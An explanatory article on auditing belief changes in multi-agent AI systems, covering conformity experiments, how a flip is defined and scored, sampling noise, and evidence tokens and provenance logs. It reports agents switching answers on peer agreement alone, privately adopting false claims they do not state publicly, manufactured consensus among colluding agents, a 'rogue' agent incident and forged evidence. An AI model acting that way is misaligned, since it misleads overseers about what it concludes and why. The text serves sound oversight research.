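# Auditing belief changes in multi-agent AI systems: tracing each change of an agent's top conclusion to recorded evidence

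## What it means to audit an agent's change of mind

When several AI agents work on the same question, they exchange messages, and some of them change their answers. Auditing such a change means checking, from the system's own records, what reached an agent before it switched. Suppose an agent that checks news claims answers "true" to a claim, while three other agents answer "false". In the next round, the first agent also answers "false". An auditor has to determine whether this agent received anything besides the other three's agreement. One of them may have attached a court record that contradicts the claim, or all three may have just said "false". The final answer is the same in both cases and may be correct in both, but an editor would trust it far more if the agent had received the court record before switching.

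### The vocabulary of an audit

*TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as a computational entity that perceives its environment and acts to achieve goals. The agents discussed here run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with memory and tools added. A tool is another program that the agent can call, such as a calculator or a search engine. Retrieval, the most useful tool for checking news, fetches passages from the web or a document store and adds them to the model's input. In a multi-agent system, several such agents work in rounds, each reading the messages it has received and then answering.

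To audit an agent's change of mind, a program must be able to record it. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026), a preprint on rules for when agents may change their answers, provides a workable way to do this. The system keeps a belief state for each agent, which is a list of candidate answers with a score or probability for each. The top conclusion is the candidate with the highest score, or the whole tied set if there is a tie. A flip is a step at which the top conclusion changes. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's belief state is 0.70 for "true" and 0.30 for "false", and that it becomes 0.35 and 0.65 after the three messages arrive. This is a flip, because the top conclusion has changed from "true" to "false". If the score for "true" had only fallen to 0.55, the agent would have lost confidence but not flipped, because "true" would still be its top conclusion.

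None of this describes what the model computes internally. Alqithami keeps the belief state outside the model, in a router that sits between the agents, checks evidence, applies updates and writes the log. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats belief as an engineering abstraction, a commitment that the system stores, updates and acts on.

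All the messages that one agent receives in one round make up an event. A message may carry an evidence token, which is a typed record of something checkable, such as a tool output or a retrieved passage, with its origin, time and context. A token is validated if it passes the system's checks of form and origin. Its content can still be false, as when a passage does come from the page it names but the page is wrong. An event with no validated token is social-only, whatever claims its messages contain. If the three agents had written "false, the ministry has denied it" without attaching the denial, the event would still be social-only. The auditor can therefore use a program to check whether the event just before the flip was social-only.

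### How often agreement alone is enough

This bookkeeping is justified because agents often switch answers without evidence. The standard test for this comes from Solomon Asch's 1951 finding that people often abandon a correct judgement once a unanimous group contradicts them. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, ran a version of it on 23 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). Each model answered a question alone, then answered again after reading that other models had chosen something else. The researchers scripted everything these peers said. The questions came from MMLU (broad multiple choice), GPQA (hard science, also multiple choice) and SimpleQA (short factual questions without answer options).

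The table gives the share of initially correct answers that switched to the peers' wrong answer, in per cent, averaged over the 23 models.

| What the scripted peers did | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, wrong | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Wrong majority, one correct dissenter | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| All wrong, answer only | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| All wrong, professing certainty | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
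| All wrong, with a brief reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

Strikingly for an auditor, a bare answer had nearly as much effect as an answer with a reason. The reason added 2.1 points on MMLU and almost nothing on GPQA. No peer supplied anything that a system could validate, so every row, including the one with reasons, describes a social-only event.

Some of these flips are less alarming than they look, because a model that guessed the right answer to a multiple-choice question has little reason to keep it. When Hussain and Nielbo counted only answers that a model had already kept against a single wrong peer, the flip rate under a unanimous group fell to 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. They also used one prompt wording per condition, so the wording could explain part of the effect. But models replaced 83.6% of the abandoned MMLU answers with the option the peers had named, which general instability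 would not produce.

Agreement also helps models that start out wrong. When their peers were unanimously right, these models adopted the correct answer 59.6% of the time on MMLU and 70.0% on GPQA. An auditor therefore can't treat a flip after a social-only event as an error. Telling agents to stand firm doesn't solve the problem either. Reflection, the strongest published prompt of this kind, saved 7.9 points of correct answers on MMLU but lost 15.3 points of useful corrections, because an agent can't tell a confident wrong peer from a confident right one from the exchange alone. Hussain and Nielbo expect retrieval or a tool call to do better because either brings in outside information, but they did not test that.

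Newer and larger models still conform to other participants' answers. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six current models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model first filled the blank in a sentence 100 times, which showed which words it favoured. It then chose between options, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that other participants had all picked the word it favoured less. If the model sometimes produced that word by itself, the word's share rose by 22 percentage points with one other participant and by 49 with ten. If the word's meaning was quite different from that of the model's favourite, its share did not change. This suggests that agreement among others moves a model between answers it already finds plausible, and many disputed news claims probably allow such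 answers. However, the test covers only ten sentences, and a blank often has several acceptable fillings, so the results show how easily models change their answers but provide little evidence about lost accuracy.

Even a meaningless label on the sender changes how often a model adopts a wrong answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. Models adopted it in 13.3% of trials when the peers had no label, 16.7% when the peers shared the model's group and 7.6% when they belonged to another group. Some of the groups had arbitrary names such as "Blue" and "Green". Asking the models to reason step by step first cut the rate for unlabelled peers to 6.7%. These rates are far below those for SimpleQA, so an auditor can't rely on a base rate from another task and needs the record of the particular case, including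 who the senders claimed to be.

### Who is connected to whom

The three agents in the opening case could influence the first one only because the system delivered their messages to it. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, varied these links among seven agents that judged 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. They used models that are old by now (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3). After each round a formula, rather than the model, set the agent's new score:

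$$s_i=\frac{\alpha\,p_i y_i+(1-\alpha)\sum_j p_j y_j}{\alpha\,p_i+(1-\alpha)\sum_j p_j}$$

Here *y* is 0 for "true" and 1 for "false", *p* is the confidence an agent reports, the sums run over the agent's neighbours, and *α* is the weight on its own view. (The original adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) A score of 0.5 or more means "false". For example, if the first agent reports "true" with confidence 0.9, its three neighbours each report "false" with confidence 0.6, and *α* is 0.5, the score is 0.90/1.35, or about 0.67, and the agent switches to "false". If *α* is 0.75 instead, the score is 0.45/1.125, or 0.40, and the agent keeps its answer of "true". The messages are the same in both cases, and the formula has no term for evidence.

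Groups with more links between agents reached agreement faster and were, on average, somewhat more accurate. With GPT-3.5 and *α* at 0.25, accuracy rose from 0.70 with two neighbours to 0.75 with six, and the average time to unanimity fell from 6.5 rounds to 5.0. Dense groups whose agents relied heavily on their neighbours also produced more errors held with high confidence, which Han and colleagues call "wrong-but-sure" cascades.

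Part of this effect is built in, since the formula passes influence along every link. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how models actually update. Across 73,080 exchanges with eight small models, he varied the model's prior position, a peer's position and the wording of the message, then read the new position from the model's output probabilities. Some models moved away from the peer, which classical averaging formulas don't allow. In simulations of 10,000 agents that followed the measured rules, the model's own drift and the wording of messages explained variation in where the group ended up, while connectivity explained almost none of it. Populations of four of the eight models settled on confident belief in false claims. Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, found over 1,280 simulations that network structure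 changed how individual agents revised their beliefs but had minimal effect on the consensus of the whole population.

So the links may be a poor guide to a group's final verdict. But they are necessary for explaining a single flip, because they determine which messages could have reached the agent. They also affect how much weight three "false" answers deserve. If two of the agents copied the third, the three answers should count as one opinion. Li and colleagues call this manufactured consensus when it is deliberate, as when a seller's own agents bid in an auction and a real buyer infers that the item must be valuable.

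### What a transcript leaves open

The transcript shows three messages followed by a new answer, but not which input changed the agent's answer. All three messages may have been necessary, or one may have been enough. A passage retrieved in the same round may have caused the change. Language models usually sample their answers with some randomness, so the agent might also have answered "false" if asked again without any messages from its peers.

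*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) shows experimentally that the visible sequence can be misleading. Its questions had an unspoken middle step. For example, to name Madrid as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to pass through Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. Three scripted peers then asserted a wrong capital. Between 8% and 90% of agents gave in, depending on which of four open-weight models they ran on. When the agents gave their second answer, Ni and Zou searched the intermediate numbers from which the model computes its output for traces of the original middle step. They compared how often that step and an unrelated control ranked among the model's 100 most prominent words. Among agents that had given in, the difference was 0.85 for one model, 0.22 and 0.24 for two others and a negligible 0.03 for the fourth. In three of the four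 models, then, agents stated the majority's answer while still representing the middle step that led to the original one.

Ni and Zou describe a represented premise rather than a belief. The premise also turned up in agents that had given no earlier answer, so a model can compute it afresh from the question. Its presence therefore doesn't establish that these agents secretly held on to their first answer. A finding in the follow-up matters more for audits. When the researchers replaced the agent's own earlier answer with the words "(answer submitted)", one model gave in on 89% of questions instead of 8%, although the peers' messages were the same. An auditor who read only those messages and wrote "switched because three peers disagreed" would have missed the effect of removing the agent's earlier answer.

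Reading everything closely is not practical. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examines an incident that involved about 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*. Having another AI do the reading also has a weakness, since METR's chief scientist described its AI analysis of the agents' reasoning as "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

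### Four missing links, and two different questions

Li and colleagues argue that current multi-agent systems fail to connect a claim to four things. The first is the origin of the evidence, including which page it came from, when it was fetched and by whom. The second is the sequence of intermediate belief states. Without it, an auditor who sees "true" at the start and "false" at the end cannot tell at which step the belief changed. The third is the update rule, which turns the old state and new messages into a new state. This rule fits on one line in the experiment by Han and colleagues, but nobody can write it down when a language model simply generates its next answer. The fourth is the causal driver of the change, which could be training, retrieval, the prompt, a tool output or communication from other agents.

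This position paper bases its diagnosis on a reading of the literature, without a survey of deployed products, and it also proposes its own architecture. Its list is still useful because the items differ in kind. Designers can choose to have a system store evidence origins, intermediate states and explicit update rules. A causal driver is harder to record because a log holds only what happened, and a causal claim is partly about what would have happened otherwise.

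An audit therefore has to distinguish a change's licence, the evidence under which the rules allowed it, from its causes, the inputs without which it would not have happened. Suppose the news-checking system accepts an agent's new scores whenever a validated passage contradicting the claim has arrived. Such a passage arrives along with the three "false" messages, the agent proposes new scores, and the router accepts them. The passage licenses the flip, but the three messages alone might have been enough to make the agent propose the same scores. Alqithami proves that if the router enforces the rules faithfully, every change of the top conclusion has a logged licence. He also notes that the router does not directly constrain a model's private reasoning, and that a rule requiring evidence can still let other features of the messages affect the outcome. Establishing the cause requires a further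 test, such as rerunning the step without the passage. Whether evidence rules make answers more accurate is a separate question. Alqithami measured a gain on 200 claims from the SciFact benchmark, but it was statistically inconclusive, and his experiments on KAIROS, a peer-pressure benchmark, showed only that agents' recorded answers stay the same when no evidence arrives.

This determines the order of an auditor's work. The auditor first defines the candidate answers and the test for a flip, since without them there is nothing to explain. The next steps are to set up evidence records that an outsider can check later and to choose a design for recording updates. The logs need a common format before anyone can compare or replay them. The search for causes has a sound basis only after these steps, and the finished trail then needs its own check. Finally, the auditor weighs the lost accuracy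 and extra storage against what the trail can establish.

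## Deciding what an agent's top conclusion is and when it has changed

To find changes in an agent's top conclusion, an auditor needs a list of candidate answers, a way to score them and a rule for comparing scores from one round to the next. Designers have several options for each, and their choices affect how many changes appear in the record.

### The top conclusion as a set

With $H$ as the list of candidates and $b_t(h)$ as the score of candidate $h$ after round $t$, the top conclusion is

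$$\mathrm{Top}(b_t)=\{h\in H : b_t(h)=\max_{h'\in H} b_t(h')\}$$

A flip occurs in round $t+1$ if $\mathrm{Top}(b_{t+1})\neq\mathrm{Top}(b_t)$.

The set of top-scoring answers usually has one member, but ties happen. Suppose the news-checking agent's scores for "true" and "false" go from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.50 and 0.50, and then to 0.45 and 0.55. The system has to print a single answer, so during the tie it prints whichever candidate comes first in its list, here "true". The printed answer changes only in the second round, but the set changes in both rounds, from {true} to {true, false} and then to {false}. If a court record arrived in the first round and only peer agreement in the second, an auditor who looked at the printed answers would find one change without evidence and would miss that the court record had already reduced "true" to a tie. The record should therefore hold the whole tied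 set and a fixed order for printing, since a random pick could change the printed answer while the scores stayed the same.

Rounding can also create ties. Scores of 0.501 and 0.499 become equal when a system stores two decimals. Alqithami proves that pulling all scores towards equality by the same proportion, which his router can do when no evidence arrives, leaves the top set unchanged. But the proof assumes exact arithmetic, and he notes that real systems need an explicit tie policy. Treating nearly equal scores as tied is risky because the pull can then change the top set without any evidence. If the pull is 10% per round and the system calls any gap under 0.01 a tie, a gap of 0.02 becomes a tie after seven rounds. The tolerance should therefore cover only rounding error.

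A tie rule designed for another purpose may not suit an audit. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted a tied team vote as incorrect. That works for measuring accuracy, but an auditor also needs to know which candidates tied.

### Where the scores come from

The router can store the scores itself. In Alqithami's design, it keeps a raw score $s(h)$ for each candidate and converts these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $b(h)=e^{s(h)}/\sum_{h'}e^{s(h')}$. A higher raw score always gives a higher probability, so the conversion never changes the top conclusion. Anyone with the stored scores can recompute the top conclusion without querying the model again. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) also computes an agent's stance score outside the model. The router still needs initial scores, which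 can come, for example, from the model's own probabilities or a separate checking model.

Asking the agent for probabilities takes less computation and works with closed models. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), for example, agents re-rank the candidate answers every round, and the researchers rescale the result to sum to one. Stated confidence can help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions each. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time, though the study was small, with only eight or nine errors per model.

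Stated confidence looks less reliable in broader tests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, meaning that another model's stated confidence more closely matched its rate of correct answers. Several models did worse than a calibrated random baseline. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, output near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that, for agents that work through many steps, stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

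These results all concern whether confidence predicts correctness, but an audit of flips depends more on whether confidence stays stable when nothing relevant has changed. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers in equivalent words, confidence shifted by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. With two candidates, a shift of 0.08 can cause a flip by lowering "true" from 0.55 to 0.47. The system should therefore use the same wording in every round. It should also ask for a score for every candidate, because a drop in one candidate's confidence from 0.60 to 0.45 doesn't show which of several alternatives, if any, now leads.

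A third source is repeated sampling, in which the system asks the same question several times from the same context and computes the share of replies that give each answer. This measures fairly directly what the agent tends to answer, but it is a poor guide to whether the answer is true. In the trivia study, all three extra samples repeated the original error for four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight. That is acceptable for an audit, which has to identify the agent's top conclusion even when it is wrong. The drawbacks are that the method requires extra calls and that sampling noise can be large.

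Token probabilities avoid that noise. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and it assigns a probability to every possible next one. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, add the opening of a final answer to the agent's context and read the probabilities of the option letters that could follow. If $X$ was the agent's previous answer and $Y$ is the answer of a peer who disagrees, they compute

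$$m=\log p(Y)-\log p(X)$$

When $m$ rises above zero, the peer's answer has become more probable than the agent's own. The method needs a fixed set of options and access to their probabilities, which many closed models don't provide.

Reading an agent's answer probabilities also forces a decision that the agent might not reach by itself. Batra and colleagues read them after an agent had seen its peers' messages but before it had written any reasoning. For agents that later changed their answer, the reading matched the new answer in 65.4% of cases for Qwen3.5-9B, 52.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and 48.5% for Gemma-4-E4B. For agents that kept their answer, it matched in 97–99% of cases. A router that read the probabilities at this point would therefore log the wrong top conclusion for about a third to a half of the agents that were about to switch. Reading them after the reasoning avoids most of this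 problem, but the record then no longer shows how much the messages had moved the agent before it began to reason.

Finally, the system can question an agent outside the conversation, as *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does at breakpoints in a recorded exchange. This can reveal beliefs that an agent's public messages hide. In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, with up to three of them pushing the same false answer. After each round, the other agents answered the question privately. When three agents pushed the false answer, the others gave it privately in 51.6% of the turns that followed the false claim but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. In most of the other turns, their public messages ignored the claim or hedged. A router that took its scores from the messages would have missed many of these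 changes.

An agent's private answer also depends on how the question is worded. Huang and colleagues returned to the saved conversations and asked the same agents again. Agents gave the false answer 58.8% of the time when the original question told them to use their knowledge and the discussion, 53.1% when asked for their own view, and 61.5% when asked for the group's conclusion. For Gemma 4, asking for its own view lowered the figure from 69.8% to 54.8%, so wording alone decided the recorded conclusion of about one agent in seven. Timing had less effect, since 87.7% of the turns with a false answer after a round also had one before it.

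Token probabilities are the best source for the router's scores when the candidates are fixed and the operator can read the probabilities, always at the same point. With a closed model, repeated private questions work better for flips that matter, and stated probabilities can serve as a quick first screen. The log has to record the method, exact wording, timing and model version, because changing any of them partway through can produce a flip.

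### Answers without a fixed list

Open-ended questions have no ready-made candidates, and the same answer can appear in different words. Suppose that an agent is asked to name a boxer and, in nine samples, answers "Hazell" three times, "James Hazell" twice and another man four times. The other man leads if answers are counted by wording, but Hazell leads five to four if they are counted by meaning. A count by wording could also show a flip if the agent merely started to use the full name less often. In the trivia study, automatic matching marked "Hazell" wrong because it differed from "James Hazell", and similar mistakes lowered measured accuracy by three to four points.

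Token probabilities have this problem too. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a question about which type of lens is thicker at the edges. One method based on the probability of the text scored "concave lens" at 0.59 and "concave" at 0.82, though both are the same correct answer. The system therefore has to group equivalent answers before it scores them. Designers should fix the grouping rule in advance and log which wordings went into which group. A rule that is too loose, such as one that merges "false" with "partly false", hides flips.

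New answers can also turn up during a run. Alqithami proposes dividing the run into stages, each with a fixed list of candidates. A new candidate enters only when validated evidence introduces it, and the system then starts a new stage with fresh scores. For example, if a retrieved passage shows that a claim was true last year but no longer is, the system adds "outdated" to "true" and "false" and assigns new scores to all three. The top conclusion may change just because of how the system assigned the new scores, so the log should mark the start of the stage and record this change separately from ordinary flips.

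Alqithami's formal guarantees hold only within a stage. He does not show that any particular way of adding candidates or resetting scores is correct, and the staged design remains a proposal. An auditor can use his results to check the flips between two resets, but needs a separate justification for each reset.

### How many apparent flips are noise

Sampling can produce a flip even when the agent has not changed. Suppose an agent answers A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the system takes nine independent samples before a round and nine after it. Each batch has a majority for A with probability 0.733, so the two batches have different majorities with probability 2 × 0.733 × 0.267, or about 39%. With 101 samples in each batch, this falls to about 4%.

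The number of samples needed depends on the gap $\Delta$ between the probabilities of the two answers, here 0.2. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the less likely answer leads or ties in a batch of $n$ samples is at most $e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$. To keep this chance below $\delta$, it is enough to take

$$n\ge\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) gives the same formula for answers chosen by majority and shows that the dependence on $1/\Delta^2$ is unavoidable in the worst case. A false flip requires an error in one of two batches, so its probability is at most $2\delta$. By the formula, keeping false flips below 5% at a gap of 0.2 takes 185 samples per batch, though an exact calculation gives only about 95. Halving the gap quadruples the number, so near-ties quickly require too many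 samples to settle.

When samples are scarce, the system can require a margin as well as a new leader. If the agent is unchanged, the difference between the two batches in the number of answers for A has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{n/2}$. A difference of more than $1.96\sqrt{n/2}$, or roughly $1.4\sqrt n$, should occur by chance only about 5% of the time, so the margin is 5 answers for batches of 9 and 14 for batches of 101. The table applies both rules to the unchanged agent and to one whose probability of answering A falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

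| Samples per batch | Condition for a flip | False flips | Real flips found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | New leader | 39% | 54% |
| 9 | New leader and a shift of at least 5 answers | 3% | 9% |
| 101 | New leader | 4% | 96% |
| 101 | New leader and a shift of at least 14 answers | 1.5% | 82% |

With nine samples, the margin removes nearly all false flips but also most of the real ones, so small batches can reveal only drastic changes. A sensible rule is to log a flip only when the margin is met, log "undetermined" when the leader changes by less than the margin, and take about 100 samples per batch for important cases. Even at a 3% error rate, ten agents that are all this undecided, compared over 16 rounds, would produce four or five false flips.

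An auditor rarely knows the gap in advance. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) offers a procedure that keeps sampling until it can certify that one answer is the model's most likely. It stops once that answer is far enough ahead of the runner-up and of any answer that has not yet appeared, so it needs no complete list of candidates. The probability of a false certificate stays below a chosen limit no matter when sampling stops. The auditor must choose the answer to certify before looking at the samples used to certify it, for instance by taking the most common answer in a small first batch and then drawing new samples. With a 2.5% limit on each certificate, an unchanged agent will be certified for one answer before a round and a different answer after it at most 5% of the time. The proof requires independent samples from an unchanging distribution, and a correctly certified answer may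 still be false, because the certificate only establishes that it is the model's most likely answer.

Taking more samples doesn't remove changes that the question itself causes. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, asked GPT-4o to reconsider questions on which five copies of it had disagreed. It changed its answer in 37% of cases, without seeing any peer's answer. On a set of hard science questions, identical calls disagreed in 22.4% of pairs. When the earlier answer was held fixed, a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, while a request to reconsider changed 16.7%. On the main benchmark, the rates ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

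An auditor should therefore set the threshold for a flip using the same model, the same wording and similar questions. Dhayalkar included a control turn in which the model was asked to reconsider without seeing a peer's message. An auditor can do the same with a sample of cases and count the flips. If 10% of answers change in the control, a similar rate after peer messages is not evidence that the messages had any effect.

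### What the scores leave out

Even a carefully measured belief state captures only part of an agent's behavior. Suppose three peers write "false" without evidence and the router keeps "true" as the agent's top conclusion. The model might now answer "false" if asked privately. It might also search for passages that contradict the claim, find one and attach it to its next message. The router would then record a change to "false" backed by evidence, although the peers' agreement had prompted the search.

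An audit of the scores therefore covers only the public state and the outputs that the router accepts. Also recording private answers would reveal some of these cases, but private answers are outputs that depend on the context too. Huang and colleagues use "private belief" only for the answer an agent gives from its current context, and Mansuri and colleagues do not claim that a private reply is what the model believes. For a system that has to justify its published verdicts, the public state is still the right thing to audit, as long as the router also blocks any final answer that does not match that state.

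## Recording evidence so that it can be checked later

A log entry such as "switched to 'false' after new evidence" is of little use to an auditor a year later. By then the source web page may have changed, the search engine may return different pages, and the operator may have replaced the model that judged the evidence. The system therefore has to store enough information at the time of the switch for someone else to repeat each check.

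### What an evidence token contains

Alqithami's minimal token has five fields: type, content, origin, time and signature. A sixth field, task context, names the case for which the system obtained the evidence. His check that a token belongs to the current task depends on this field. The signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that others can verify. It must cover all the other fields, or an attacker could keep a genuine passage and change its date.

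The table fills in one record of each kind for an invented claim, that a city council cut its 2026 library budget by 40%.

| Field | Tool result | Retrieved passage | Verifier's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Calculation | Web passage | Entailment label |
| Content | Input: 5.0 and 4.4; output: a fall of 12% | "The library service receives 4.4 million, down from 5.0 million." | Passage contradicts "The council cut its 2026 library budget by 40%"; confidence 0.94 |
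| Origin | Calculator; hashes of input and output | Council's budget page; hashes of address and passage | Verifier 2; hashes of the model and of the passage it read |
| Time | 9 March 2026, 10:02:14 | 9 March 2026, 10:02:09 | 9 March 2026, 10:02:17 |
| Task context | Case 118 | Case 118 | Case 118 |
| Signature | Tool server's | Retrieval server's | Verifier 2's |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from longer data. Changing one character of the passage changes its hash, so an auditor can use the hash to confirm that a stored copy matches what the agent received. Nobody can recover the passage from the hash alone, so the system also has to keep the copy.

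The router checks each type differently. It can repeat a calculation and compare the outputs. A web page may have changed since the agent read it, so for a passage the router checks that the source is on an approved list and that the date falls within the permitted window. For a judgment, it checks that the verifier used the agreed model on exactly the logged input. Alqithami's template for a judgment has no time field, but his freshness rule requires an issue time for every accepted token, so the record above includes one.

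### Authentic, fresh, relevant and true

People often call evidence "verified" after checking only one of these properties. A token is authentic if it comes from its stated origin. An attacker who steals the retrieval server's key can sign an invented passage that will pass the signature check. Whether the forgery then causes a flip depends on the system's contract, the rules published in advance that state which evidence permits which update. Another rule may take priority, or the permitted update may be too small.

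Freshness concerns age. For a token $\tau$ issued at $\mathrm{Time}(\tau)$, Alqithami requires

$$0\le t-\mathrm{Time}(\tau)\le\Delta$$

where $t$ is the current time and $\Delta$ is the longest permitted age. A token with a future date fails too. If every available token is older than $\Delta$, the reuse of stale evidence can't permit any update that requires evidence. Without such a rule, an agent might rely on last year's budget page because it still has the page in memory. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, describe this failure: old memories can override new observations because nothing marks them as expired.

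The freshness rule has two gaps. First, a retrieved passage's issue time is the time of retrieval, so a page written in 2019 and fetched this morning counts as fresh. The publication date, where there is one, needs its own field. Second, the rule doesn't prevent the router from counting the same evidence repeatedly within the window. In Alqithami's worked example, a contradicting token divides the odds of "true" by four, which lowers a probability of 0.60 to 0.27. If three peers forward the same passage in successive rounds and the router counts it each time, the probability falls to 0.02. The router can avoid this by keeping a list of tokens it has already used or by using an update that has no further effect when repeated.

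Comparing identifiers partly settles whether a token concerns the task. It would exclude from case 118 a passage about another city's libraries that was retrieved for case 117. But suppose the search for case 118 returns a council notice that library opening hours will fall by 40%, and the agent cites it in support of the budget claim. The citation is genuine, recent and attached to the right case, but a cut in opening hours doesn't establish a claim about the budget. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agent systems record evidence, therefore separates "cited" from "supported". A citation is only the agent's own declaration, so someone or something must compare the source with the claim to establish support.

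Finally, the content of a relevant token can be false. If a council employee typed 4.4 million instead of 3.0 million, the page is still authentic, fresh and relevant, but the claim of a 40% cut is true after all. An auditor can't detect the error from the token alone and needs a second source, such as the council's accounts. An audit report should state which properties the system checked rather than use the word "verified" on its own.

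### How a passage comes to support or contradict an answer

A fixed rule can connect a tool's output to the candidate answers. For example, a computed cut might count as contradicting "true" if it differs from the claimed figure by more than one percentage point. Ordinary text needs interpretation, and for this Alqithami proposes an entailment model, a language model that classifies whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

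The system first restates the candidate answer as a full claim. For example, "true" becomes "The council cut its 2026 library budget by 40%". It then gives the model the passage and this claim. The model returns a score for each label, and the system compares the scores with thresholds fixed in advance. With a threshold of 0.90, a contradiction score of 0.94 counts as a contradiction, while 0.89 counts as neutral. Finally, the system signs and logs the label, score, claim, model version and a hash of the exact input.

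Each of these steps can go wrong. If the system restates the other candidate, "false", as "The council did not cut its library budget", the passage contradicts both candidates, because it reports a 12% cut. A better restatement is "The council did not cut its library budget by 40%". The passage may also lack context, for example if the sentence before it says that these figures come from a draft the council rejected. Finally, the model has to work out that a fall from 5.0 to 4.4 million is not a 40% cut, so the calculator and its fixed rule are a safer basis here.

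A small difference in score can have a large effect if it moves a label across the threshold. A higher threshold excludes more mistaken labels but also more genuine evidence. Logging the score lets an auditor see how close it was to the threshold and which changes in the agent's top conclusion would disappear under a stricter one.

If the model version is fixed, an auditor who runs the model on the same input should get the same label, even if that label is wrong. If the operator has changed the model, a different label could come from the new model or from an altered log, and the auditor can't tell which. Alqithami's design confines the risk of misreading to the labelling step, where others can inspect it, but he doesn't claim to remove it. His SciFact experiment used a restricted version of the design, with entailment labels on retrieved passages, and he notes that a system facing attackers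 would also need authenticated origins.

### Linking the evidence to the steps

Separate tokens don't show how the agent came to search for the budget page or what the router did with it. A provenance graph adds these links. The usual vocabulary is PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) with three basic classes: entities are data, activities are processes, and agents are the people or programs responsible for them. The library case, read backwards from the flip, looks like this:

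| From | PROV relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| New scores | was generated by | Router's update |
| Router's update | used | Contradiction label |
| Contradiction label | was generated by | Run of the entailment model |
| Run of the entailment model | used | Budget passage |
| Budget passage | was generated by | Web search |
| Web search | was informed by | Model call that wrote the query |
| Model call that wrote the query | used | Prompt containing the peers' messages |

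*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to the parts of an AI agent. It has separate classes for a tool execution, a model call, the prompt, the response and the model, including the model's provider and settings. Software wrapped around the tools and model calls records these as the agent runs. A user can then trace a bad result either back to a prompt, or forwards to everything that depended on it.

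They demonstrated this on a metal 3D-printing process at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. A simulation scores the possible settings for the next layer, and an agent running on GPT-4o chooses one. Each choice feeds into the next, so in a print that can have thousands of layers, one error can affect many later ones. The evaluation was preliminary because the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still being developed.

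PROV has no relation for "supports" or "contradicts". It records how one thing came from another, but judging support requires comparing their contents. Wang and colleagues add both relations and distinguish using an input from depending on it. For example, an agent may read ten passages while its answer depends on only one. Software can log which passages the agent read, but finding out which ones the answer depends on requires rerunning the agent or tracking how information flowed through the system.

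They also recommend labeling each link by how it was made. The system records some links as it runs, a person or model infers others afterwards, and the agent declares the rest, for example by citing a source. An auditor can check the system's links against the log. Inferred and declared links are judgments, so a graph that draws all three kinds alike makes the evidence for a change of conclusion look stronger than it is.

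### What current systems trace

Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and compared 27 systems and benchmarks, counting each closely related pair as one. Ten of the 27 trace an agent's run step by step, eight trace individual tool calls, and four trace the individual arguments that an agent passes to a tool, such as the recipient of an email. Only five trace individual claims, and they cover only retrieval. The four that cover messages between agents are all among the ten that trace steps.

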